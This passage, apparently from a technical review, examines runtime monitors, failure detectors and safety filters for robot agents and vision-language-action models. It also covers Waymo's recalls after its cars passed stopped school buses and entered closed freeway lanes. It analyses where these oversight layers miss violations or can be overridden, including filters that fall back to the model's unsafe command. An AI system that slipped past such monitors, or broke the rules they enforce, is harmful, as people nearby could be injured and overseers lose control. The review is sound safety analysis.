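detection rate = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the share of trials in environment *i*. The four environments were equally common and had settings of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the formula gives 0.60. Qin and colleagues attribute the extra 1.3 percentage points to repeated chances to detect the same violation. With *k* independent looks, the watcher catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Looks on a real robot are often not independent, since a person hidden behind a cabinet will probably still be hidden a tenth of a second later.

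To address the criticism that the test was circular, the researchers also gave all four environments the same setting and varied it from 0 to 1. The detection rate rose from 0% to 96.4% but didn't follow the formula closely. At a setting of 0.6, it was 46.9%.

These runs also cast doubt on the figure for unsafe continuation. The violations that the watcher detected and those that continued unsafely add up to 79.6% of the total at every reported setting up to 0.6, and to 96.4% at 0.8 and above. The difference is almost exactly the one-sixth of violations in which a person comes too close, and the watcher responds to people only when the setting is above 0.7. At lower settings, the simulation therefore seems to count these violations as neither detected nor continuing unsafely. If every missed violation counted as continuing unsafely, the figure in the table would be 38.7% instead of 22.2%.

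The same cutoff explains the low detection rate for people. Only the environment shared with people has a setting above 0.7, so the watcher ignores people in the other three, including the one that represents a restricted physical robot. Raising the setting everywhere might solve this, but Qin and colleagues warn that it would cause more false alarms. They report no false-alarm rate for the watcher.

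The recovery figures have a similar weakness. Recovery succeeded about 90% of the time even when the setting was zero and the watcher detected nothing, so the recovery manager must have learned of the failures some other way. A robot that drops a vial without noticing has no other way to learn of it. Rollback attempts had preset success rates of 88% to 92% for skills that supported rollback. Other skills could not be rolled back, which brought the overall rate down to 53.3%. Even a successful rollback can leave a spill on the floor.

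The study used no physical robot, and some of its comparisons had only one possible outcome. Methods without a watcher could not detect anything during execution. The AutoRT and RoboGuard reconstructions used the same admission and policy rules as the full layer, so all three intercepted the same share of unauthorised actions.

It is still a useful test of the architecture. Admission, rule checks, watching and recovery can run as separate components outside the agent, and if one is removed, the others do not make up for its absence. How often a watcher would notice a person or a slipping bottle depends on real sensors, which other researchers have tested.

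### Rules written with reference pictures

A monitor enforcing a rule such as "hold the bottle until it reaches the bench" has to detect from a camera image whether the gripper is holding anything. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define such conditions with reference images. A pretrained vision network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together. A condition holds when the current embedding is within a chosen distance of a reference embedding. Engineers can combine conditions with the usual temporal-logic operators.

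In one example, the rule is that the object must always look "not grasped", and the maximum allowed distance is 0.409. The distance rises over four frames, from 0.327 in the first to 0.374, 0.403 and then 0.427. The monitor raises an alert on the fourth frame, when the gripper has closed on the object.

In a simulated driving task, the monitor recognised 94% of the frames in which the car was in a forbidden zone, but about three in ten of the frames it flagged were false alarms. It recognised 83% of the frames in which the car had reached a goal, and 87% of its goal detections were right. The researchers then used example runs to choose a more cautious threshold, which raised recognition of the goal to 93% but lowered the share of correct detections to 79%. With this threshold, the monitor should miss nothing it is meant to detect in at least 90% of new runs, provided that conditions such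 as the camera's position are the same as in the examples.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the monitor on five recordings from physical robots. Its output matched labels derived from gripper readings on 94% of frames on average, and it got the order of events right in four of the five. A small vision-language model matched the labels on 56.7% of frames. Because these were recordings, the monitor never had to stop a robot in time. The method also depends on the vision network distinguishing the situations that matter, so it would be little help in telling bleach from water in identical beakers.

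### Failure detectors and a simple clock

Nobody can write a rule or take a picture for every way in which a learned control policy might fail, so another type of monitor looks for signs that the policy may fail. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), scores two signs: unfamiliar camera images and widely scattered proposals for the next movement. It raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, and it predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either score is high gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The paper suggests this option where failures could endanger people.

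Robot failures show up in different ways, so some monitors combine two signals. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which looks for erratic movement and separately asks a vision-language model whether the robot has stopped making progress. It aims to detect failures as they happen rather than predict them. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) pairs a signal that is better at catching jerky movement with one that is better at catching endless retries. Only the combination worked reliably across tasks.

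High scores for such detectors can be misleading. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until time runs out. Any alarm that goes off late enough will therefore flag the failures and not the successes. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a clock that has no sensors. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged.

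The largest gap was on PushT, where the clock scored 97.1% and FIPER 71.2%. Both caught nearly all the failures, but FIPER raised false alarms in about 56% of the successful runs, compared with 6% for the clock. When Li and colleagues looked only at runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length, where the clock can do no better than chance (50%), FIPER's balanced accuracy on PushT was 53.3%.

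FIPER did better on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms. It was clearly ahead of the clock on two tasks, and the clock never scored significantly higher. In a separate test with 1,248 new episodes and a different control policy, adding camera information to the robot's own state and actions improved the ranking of failures above successes by only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues had set 0.02 as the smallest improvement that would matter in practice, and they conclude that useful early warning of failures remains unproven.

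*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested its monitor on a stove task. The monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. With only 11 failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. In another of the paper's comparisons, two monitors caught 99% and 95% of failures, but their median alarms came 10 and 25 steps after the failure had begun.

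### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

An accurate alarm is of little use if it comes too late to act on. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured what could still be done at different points in a simulation by saving its state at regular intervals and restarting it many times from each saved point. After a restart, either the control policy simply continued, or a fixed recovery routine first paused the robot, released any held object and drew the arm back.

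Of 66 failures examined for one control policy, 14 had at least one point from which continuing offered a reasonable chance of success, defined as about 50%. With the recovery routine as a second option, the number rose to 34. Under other conditions the routine made success less likely, so a recovery routine that helps one robot may hinder another.

False alarms also waste time, because the robot abandons a run that would have succeeded. In the researchers' calculations, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worse than no detector if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, because the unnecessary resets would outweigh its savings. A simple monitor that they tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate was worse than no monitor.

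All the failures in that study were timeouts that harmed nothing. The limit changes when a failure can break something. If a fraction *p* of runs fail, stopping a failure saves *S*, and a false alarm costs *C*, a detector that catches every failure breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose 5% of the laboratory's errands fail and each false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit. If stopping a failure prevents only a delay, a loss of 0.5 units, the limit on false alarms is 2.6%. If it saves a bottle of solvent and the cleaning, a loss of 10 units, the limit is about 53%. The laboratory should therefore tolerate many more false alarms from a monitor that prevents spills than from one that prevents delays.

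To prevent a spill, the alarm still has to come before it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) checks the current camera image and also predicts the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

### Checking whether the action worked

A gripper can close on nothing and still report that its movement finished normally. Thea, the robot software that Wang and colleagues developed, therefore uses a separate vision-language model to evaluate every attempt to handle an object. This evaluator receives only camera images and a short description of the expected result, so the agent's own report cannot influence the assessment. For some learned skills, the evaluator also checks during the movement and can stop it partway.

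The researchers tested the evaluator on 90 moments from three physical robots, split equally between successes, failures and actions still in progress. It judged 93.3% of them correctly. In the other six, it reported success when the action had failed (two cases) or was still in progress (four cases). With only 30 failures in the test, the true rate of missed failures could be above 20%.

Thea updates its map of objects only after the evaluator confirms success, so a false confirmation also introduces an error into the map. If the evaluator wrongly confirms that the robot has picked up a bottle, the map no longer shows the bottle where it actually is. Later rule checks that rely on the map will then use incorrect information.

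Wang and colleagues calculate that a robot whose steps each succeed 80% of the time would complete a five-step task 33% of the time without retries. With this evaluator and up to five attempts per step, it would complete the task 91% of the time. Like their earlier calculation, this one assumes that a step can still be retried after a failed attempt. The researchers leave force limits and safety around people to future work.

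PhyAgentOS also checks results with a separate verifier. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAgentOS*, combine it with five safeguards:

- A check before the task rejects combinations of skill and robot that do not fit together, for example because a required sensor is missing.
- Converters translate commands into the robot's own units and coordinates.
- SafetyGuard rejects or limits commands that exceed bounds on position, speed or acceleration, or makes the robot halt.
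- Heartbeat monitoring ends the task if one of the programs involved stops responding.
- The robot's own limits, collision detection and emergency stop remain active if everything above them fails.

The last safeguard is especially important because the program that supervises tasks checks for new instructions by rereading files at intervals, which adds delay. The researchers describe testing the first check, SafetyGuard and the emergency stop on physical robots, but they report no rejection rates or stopping times. They also describe the hardware inconsistently. In the text, they call the Franka Research 3 arm the main platform for handling objects, but in the list of robots they mark it as simulated only.

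In 250 simulated household episodes, a second attempt guided by the verifier raised one control policy's success rate from 17.6% to 26.8%. On a simulated benchmark of five-step sequences, guided retries raised another policy's rate of completing the full sequence from 38.9% to 45.6%. The verifier ran only after a first attempt had failed, so these results do not measure how well it detects failures during ordinary work. Only the assisted robot got a second attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt alone.

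### The person who has to respond

When these systems reach a case they cannot settle, they ask a person, but there is little evidence about how well that works. In Qin and colleagues' test of human override, the gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and all of those requests went ahead without the gate. But the approvals were random, so the test shows only that the gate acts on the answer it receives. Wang and colleagues show a robot asking which drink to bring when it cannot find water, but they do not measure how quickly or carefully people answer such questions.

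In the stove task, the monitor's median alarm came two seconds before the operator intervened. This suggests that an alarm gives software plenty of time to stop an arm, but gives too little time to a supervisor who is looking at something else. If the supervisor needs three seconds to look up, understand the alarm and press stop, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 1.5 m before it starts to brake. Having the robot pause first and ask afterwards, as in Qin and colleagues' errand, is safer as long as pausing is itself safe.

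False alarms also take up the supervisor's attention. Suppose the laboratory's robot runs 20 errands a day, one of which fails, and its monitor performs as well as the one on the stove task. The supervisor would get about three alarms a day, and roughly three out of four would be false. With ten robots, the supervisor would get about 30 a day and might start dismissing them without looking.

The laboratory could measure the quality of approvals by adding deliberate mistakes to the queue, such as a request to discard a sample that someone still needs, and preventing the robot from acting on the answer. If a chemist caught 27 of 30 such mistakes, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 73% and 98%. The test should run during ordinary work and again some months later, because a chemist who knows about the test, or has only just started approving requests, is likely to read them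 more carefully than usual.

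## Experiments: correcting the motions of learned control policies

A monitor that stops the robot leaves the task unfinished. If the only problem is that the arm is about to hit a rack of vials, a small change to its path would be enough. A safety filter can make such a change, and several recent experiments add one to a vision-language-action model.

Vision-language-action models are hard to check because they produce no readable plan. RoboGuard can search a plan for a forbidden room, but these models output only numbers for how far the hand should move and turn next and whether the gripper should open. The numbers don't show whether the robot is handling a vial. Engineers can either correct the motion after the model outputs it or train the model to output different motions.

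### From a camera image to a corrected command

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a filter called AEGIS to π0.5, the best overall model in LIBERO-Safety, without retraining it. The filter first has to turn a picture into a shape that it can measure distances to:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
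2. An object detector draws a box around that object in the image.
3. Depth readings from two cameras turn the pixels in the box into points in space. Software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The software encloses the remaining points in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.

The barrier function *h* is the gap between the two ellipsoids. For each command from π0.5, the filter finds the nearest command that satisfies

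*ḣ* ≥ −10*h*

The gripper may approach the carton at up to 0.5 m/s when the gap is 5 cm, and at up to 0.1 m/s when the gap is 1 cm. A gripper heading straight for the carton at 0.2 m/s therefore keeps its speed until it is 2 cm away. Suppose that at 1 cm the model commands 0.2 m/s towards the carton and 0.1 m/s sideways. In the simplest case, the filter halves the forward speed and leaves the sideways speed alone, so the gripper starts to slide past. The calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds per command.

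Hu and colleagues tested their AEGIS filter on SafeLIBERO, their benchmark of 32 simulated tabletop scenes with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. When the hand could move but not turn, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. Task success rose from 50.9% to 68.1%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. But when the hand could also turn, the filter reduced success on the longest tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%.

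Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the system has found the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. More than a fifth of the runs still ended in a collision because these conditions often failed. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced the object, or the software discarded too many points, which made the ellipsoid too small. Other parts of the arm, which the proof does not cover, also hit things.

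### Moving obstacles and the rest of the arm

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start, so its ellipsoid stays in the old position if someone moves the carton. Querying a large vision-language model before every command would take too long. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get the information they need from π0.5 itself. The model contains many attention heads, components that give more weight to some parts of the image than to others. One head consistently gives the most weight to the object the arm is approaching.

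At every step, their filter exempts that object and treats everything else it tracks as an obstacle. If no object has a clear lead, it exempts nothing. Reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available between commands. If no safe command exists, the robot stops.

In 800 simulated runs with moving obstacles, the arm collided in 26.9% of runs with this filter and in 70.8% with a stand-in for AEGIS that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. With stationary obstacles, the arm collided in 27.4% of runs with the attention-guided filter and in 20.8% with the stand-in. The attention head indicates only what the model is reaching for, which may not be what the user wanted. If π0.5 reaches for the wrong bottle, the filter will probably exempt that bottle.

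Both of these filters protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock over a glass. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, but not the elbow or upper arm. In stationary scenes, the extra coverage reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2% of runs. The filter also follows the hazard by tracking small patches of the camera image. When the hazard moved 30 cm, tracking it at least once every 20 commands reduced collisions from 30.3% to between 22.8% and 24.8% of runs.

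Much of this protection came from runs in which the robot avoided the hazard but did not finish its task. In stationary scenes, such runs rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with the five ellipsoids. A more serious weakness is that when the software finds no command that satisfies all five conditions, it carries out the model's original command and logs the event. The protection can therefore disappear when the arm is hardest to keep safe. A laboratory should have the arm stop instead, wherever stopping is safe.

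Agarwal also tested the filter on a small physical robot arm while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true contact rate with the filter could be between about 4% and 46%.

VLPSA, the filter of Wilkinson and colleagues, covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It divides the space around the robot into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive elsewhere, so it can serve as a barrier function for all obstacles at once. The filter enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the robot's surface. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around that object. Without the added points, the share of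 collision-free runs fell from 91.2% to 76.7%.

Smaller cells make the map more accurate but take longer to process. With 1 cm cells everywhere, one update took 262 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1 m/s moves 26 cm. Wilkinson and colleagues instead used 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells around the task, which cut the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

They also retested AEGIS in the same 1,600 simulated runs, giving it the correct obstacle so that its vision-language model could not name the wrong one. VLPSA collided in 8.8% of runs and AEGIS in 27.0%. But VLPSA completed fewer tasks, 55.5% against 68.1%, and the two were nearly equal in tasks completed without a collision, at 52.1% and 54.4%. In some failures, the robot tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. Which filter is better therefore depends on how much harm a collision would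 do. A warehouse moving cardboard boxes might prefer AEGIS because it completes more tasks, while a laboratory moving glass bottles of acid would have good reason to choose VLPSA.

The hardware evidence for these two filters comes from demonstrations, and neither study reports a count of physical trials and collisions. With VLPSA, a physical arm placed a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. Videos from Hu and colleagues show AEGIS avoiding obstacles in two tasks.

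### Training the limits into the model

Training can also teach limits that are hard to express as a distance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a model in simulated homes with five kinds of hazard:

- tight corners where the robot gets stuck
- obstacles that it has seen but that are now out of view
- fragile objects close to the target
- precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table
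- dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

The researchers use a constrained Markov decision process that limits the average number of violations. Training adjusts the penalty for violations to meet this limit, which the researchers set at 20% of the number recorded for a model trained only for task success.

Compared with that model, SafeVLA reduced the average cost per run from 12.4 to 1.9 when the robot had to find an object and from 7.1 to 0.4 when it had to pick one up. Success rose slightly in both tasks. When the task was impossible, the model trained for success alone kept bumping into things and averaged a cost of 71.7, compared with 2.2 for SafeVLA. The hazards in the training scenes were important, since a model trained in simple one-room scenes without them had a cost of 5.0 instead of 1.9 for finding objects.

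None of this guarantees that a particular run will be safe. The budget limits an average, so it can permit rare disasters, as the laboratory's solvent budget did. The limit also covers only the training scenes, and nothing checks the model's commands once the robot is in use. When the researchers changed the colours in the test scenes, the cost rose from 1.9 to 3.1 for finding objects and from 0.4 to 1.8 for picking them up. These costs are still low, but a filter with a correct map would enforce the same distance whatever the colour of the walls. Zhang and colleagues ran their model on a physical two-armed robot and describe its obstacle avoidance as effective, but they give no trial counts.

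Later training methods have reduced violations further. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. The model learns only from its task reward when the network estimates that it can, and otherwise learns only to return to safety. Across five test environments, the safety cost was on average 57% lower than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. Because the estimate relies on limited data and a vision-language model's safety scores, Tayal and Nambi present their safety results as measurements, not a guarantee.

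### When a correction leads somewhere unfamiliar

A filter that keeps the arm safe can still make the task fail. Hu and colleagues noticed that π0.5 sometimes behaved erratically after AEGIS had steered the arm over an obstacle, because the model's training had rarely included such high positions. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, testing π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on a physical arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. Each condition had 20 runs.

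Both models collided in every run without a filter and in none with a filter that follows the AEGIS design. Despite the collisions, π0.5 completed 30% of its sponge runs and 45% of its drawer runs without the filter, but only 5% on each task with it. GR00T N1.5 completed 40% of its filtered runs on each task.

The remedy was to vary the demonstrations. Each model had learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task and 150 additional ones, which differed by condition. In the first condition, used for comparison, the additional ones were also ordinary. In the second, the demonstrator took curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way. In the third, an obstacle blocked the path and the demonstrator went over it or around either side. With the filter on, success rose to 65–75% in the second condition and 75–90% in the third. The amount of data was the same in all three, so the variety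 must account for the improvement.

The first alternative may be more useful in practice because nobody has to know in advance what the obstacles will be. In every test on unfamiliar obstacle sizes, types and positions, both alternatives beat the ordinary demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points.

π0.5 still needed the filter, even with the varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, π0.5 avoided the familiar obstacles in the sponge task in 80% of runs after the first kind of training and 65% after the second. It avoided unfamiliar obstacles in 50% and 35% of runs, respectively.

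The filter allowed no collisions in 240 runs with familiar obstacles. If the runs were independent, the true collision rate in such scenes is probably below about 1.2%. AEGIS did much worse in simulation, perhaps because an obstacle in a cluttered scene is harder to detect than a single prominent one.

A safe correction can also leave a robot unable to finish its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot looking for an apple. The original model kept retrying a blocked move and failed, with a safety cost of 23. A method that checked only the next move ended the run early without the apple, at a cost of 3. The paper's method compares several of the model's candidate moves when an alarm goes off and favours those that seem to leave a safe way to finish. It reached the apple at a cost of 11. Across six simulated settings, it lowered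 the average cost by between 1.9% and 57.5% and kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original model's.

### Comparing the trials

In the table, "before" means the unfiltered model, or for SafeVLA the model trained for success alone. Task success includes runs with collisions.

| Study | Where | Runs per condition | Violations before | Violations after | Success before | Success after |
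| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues, hand can move and turn | Simulation | 1,600 | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, stationary obstacles | Simulation | 1,600 | 82.3% | 27.4% | 56.4% | 69.3% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | Simulation | 800 | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Agarwal, six hazard conditions | Simulation | 3,744 | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
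| Agarwal, hazard carried by hand | Physical arm | 16 | 11 runs | 3 runs | 13 runs | 11 runs |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation | 1,600 | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, finding and picking up | Simulation | Held-out test set | Average cost 43.4 | Average cost 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, π0.5 with sponge, filter only | Physical arm | 20 | 20 runs | 0 runs | 6 runs | 1 run |
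| Huang and colleagues, same task, filter and obstacle demonstrations | Physical arm | 20 | 20 runs | 0 runs | 6 runs | 15 runs |

Small differences between rows mean little because the studies count collisions differently. Agarwal counts any run in which the hazard moves more than 1 mm, even if the arm never touches it. If only runs with recorded contact are counted, the collision rate in the six hazard conditions falls from 53.9% to 13.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues exclude contacts that the simulator reports while the objects are still visibly apart. Even the unfiltered π0.5 therefore has different collision rates across studies in the same stationary scenes.

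### Hazards that have no shape

All four filters work from the positions of the arm and the objects around it, so they would let the arm pour bleach into acid, just as a speed cap would. Opening the gripper high above the floor doesn't violate a barrier condition either, because the arm has not come close to anything. A correction could even cause a spill, because each filter can turn the hand to avoid an obstacle and none of their barrier conditions requires an open beaker to stay upright. Engineers could add a limit on tilt, which a robot can measure from its joints.

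Training could cover some of these hazards if the simulator can detect the harm. SafeVLA learned to keep away from hot stoves because its simulator, AI2-THOR, could register contact with one. AI2-THOR does not model chemical reactions, so it would not detect the harm from mixing bleach and acid.

A rule against mixing chemicals is easier to enforce if a planner uses the vision-language-action model as one skill among several. The planner can then issue a readable request such as "pour bottle 12 into beaker 3", and software can check both containers against the laboratory's records before the arm moves. If a single model converts the chemist's words directly into motor commands, the only text to check is the chemist's instruction, which may not identify either liquid (for example, "Empty the bottle into the beaker").

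## Deployed vehicles and accident investigations

Most of the physical trials described so far consisted of a few dozen runs in one or two rooms. Driverless taxis have a far longer record, and traffic law gives them explicit rules to follow. Software from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, publishes recall reports and parts of its investigation files, so outsiders can follow how a particular rule failed, what the company changed and what happened next.

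### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with no safety operator on board stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet had driven.

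Waymo's engineers identified a cause the same month. The company's software includes features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the path while the bus's stop arm was still out.

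The priority-vehicle features had existed for some time without causing this problem. It began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Using the new predictions, the software began to classify cars waiting at a school bus as blocking someone.

In terms of ranked rules, the software had put getting out of the way above staying put, and the remedy reversed that order. Waymo says the wrong ranking did no harm until a change to the prediction software brought the two rules into conflict. A developer who reran the school-bus tests only when the school-bus rule changed would therefore have missed the fault.

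Waymo installed the correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also wrote to the school district in Austin, Texas, to say that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November with a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), that listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's letter. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

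Those five violations are weaker evidence against the correction than the district suggested. The rollout finished on 17 November, so some of the cars may still have been running the old software. All 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault are dated between 25 September and 14 November.

The district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Such a rule is crude, but it prevents the cars from illegally passing school buses during those hours, whatever the cause of the fault. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

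Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after all of them had received the new software. The company reported no collisions and pointed out that a car's systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while it passed a bus.

### A wrong answer from remote staff

The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 violations by 23 January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine occurred before the August software release, the fault described in the recall can't explain all the violations.

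The inquiry's first published findings, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car drove past the bus, as did five other cars, four before the Waymo and one after.

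The car was right when it first decided to stop, and it committed a violation because it asked a person. The earlier calculation of when a robot should ask included only the mistakes that a person catches, but a person can also introduce new ones. Suppose that, in doubtful cases, the car reads a bus's signals correctly 95% of the time and the remote employee 98% of the time. If the employee's answer simply replaces the car's reading, the car wrongly drives past 2% of the buses whose signals are on. If the car may drive on only when both find the signals off, it wrongly passes a bus only when both are mistaken, which would happen at about 0.1% of those buses if their errors were independent. But it would also wait needlessly at about 7% of the buses whose signals are off.

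Remote staff play no part in Waymo's account of the original fault. NHTSA had already asked about them on 3 December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which covers the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria the car or an employee may use to decide whether to proceed. In the January incident, a wrong answer from remote staff let one car proceed after the correction was in place. That incident doesn't show how many of the others happened the same way, and the NTSB's preliminary report does not determine the probable cause.

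### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" (RQ26006), covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had been adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is consistent with NHTSA's statement if most of the later violations happened in the winter. But citations are an imperfect count of violations, because a camera or witness has to catch the violation and someone has to decide to issue a ticket. School buses also run much less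 during the summer holidays, which make up a good part of the period since March.

The rate of incidents may have fallen after the correction, even though most incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and the period since is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 21 in the following year, most would have come after the correction, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 80%. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change. The correction did not end the violations, however, and NHTSA uses a recall query to try to find out why.

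### Driving into closed freeway lanes

A second rule failed in a similar way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In Phoenix, Waymo recorded one such event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about planned closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

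Waymo gives two causes for the May events, which may have occurred together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too high a priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. Only the second is a ranking error. Always giving top priority to avoiding construction zones would also be wrong, because driving between cones may be better than hitting a stalled lorry if nobody is working behind the cones.

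The remedy changed the ranking, improved recognition and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

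Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, for which it had no remedy yet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company reported no related collisions or injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

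A separate recall filed the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision that happened after something briefly blocked a car's view of the officer it had been obeying. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Like the monitor for the storeroom door, the software has to store the last instruction and follow it until a new one arrives. Waymo had finished installing a fix on 6 November.

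### Fewer crashes and a rule still broken

Waymo's crash record looks much better than its record with school buses. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when the company announced the first recall, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. A 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found a similar difference when it compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury.

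These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study's data end in January 2025, before the software release that caused the school-bus fault, and cover surface streets, not freeways, so the study could not have detected either of the faults that led to the recalls.

Newer crash figures might not reveal them either, because stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving. The fleet drove roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks when it received the 12 citations, which is less than one citation per million miles. The share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally would be more useful. If the cars met one stopped bus every 100,000 miles, they were cited at about one bus in 12, or about one in 117 if they met one every 10,000 miles. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but the public filings don't contain it.

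A violation leads to a crash only if someone is in the way and the car fails to avoid them. Austin and Atlanta had together counted 32 violations by January 2026, with no reported collisions. That is too few cases to rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision rate as high as about 9% per violation.

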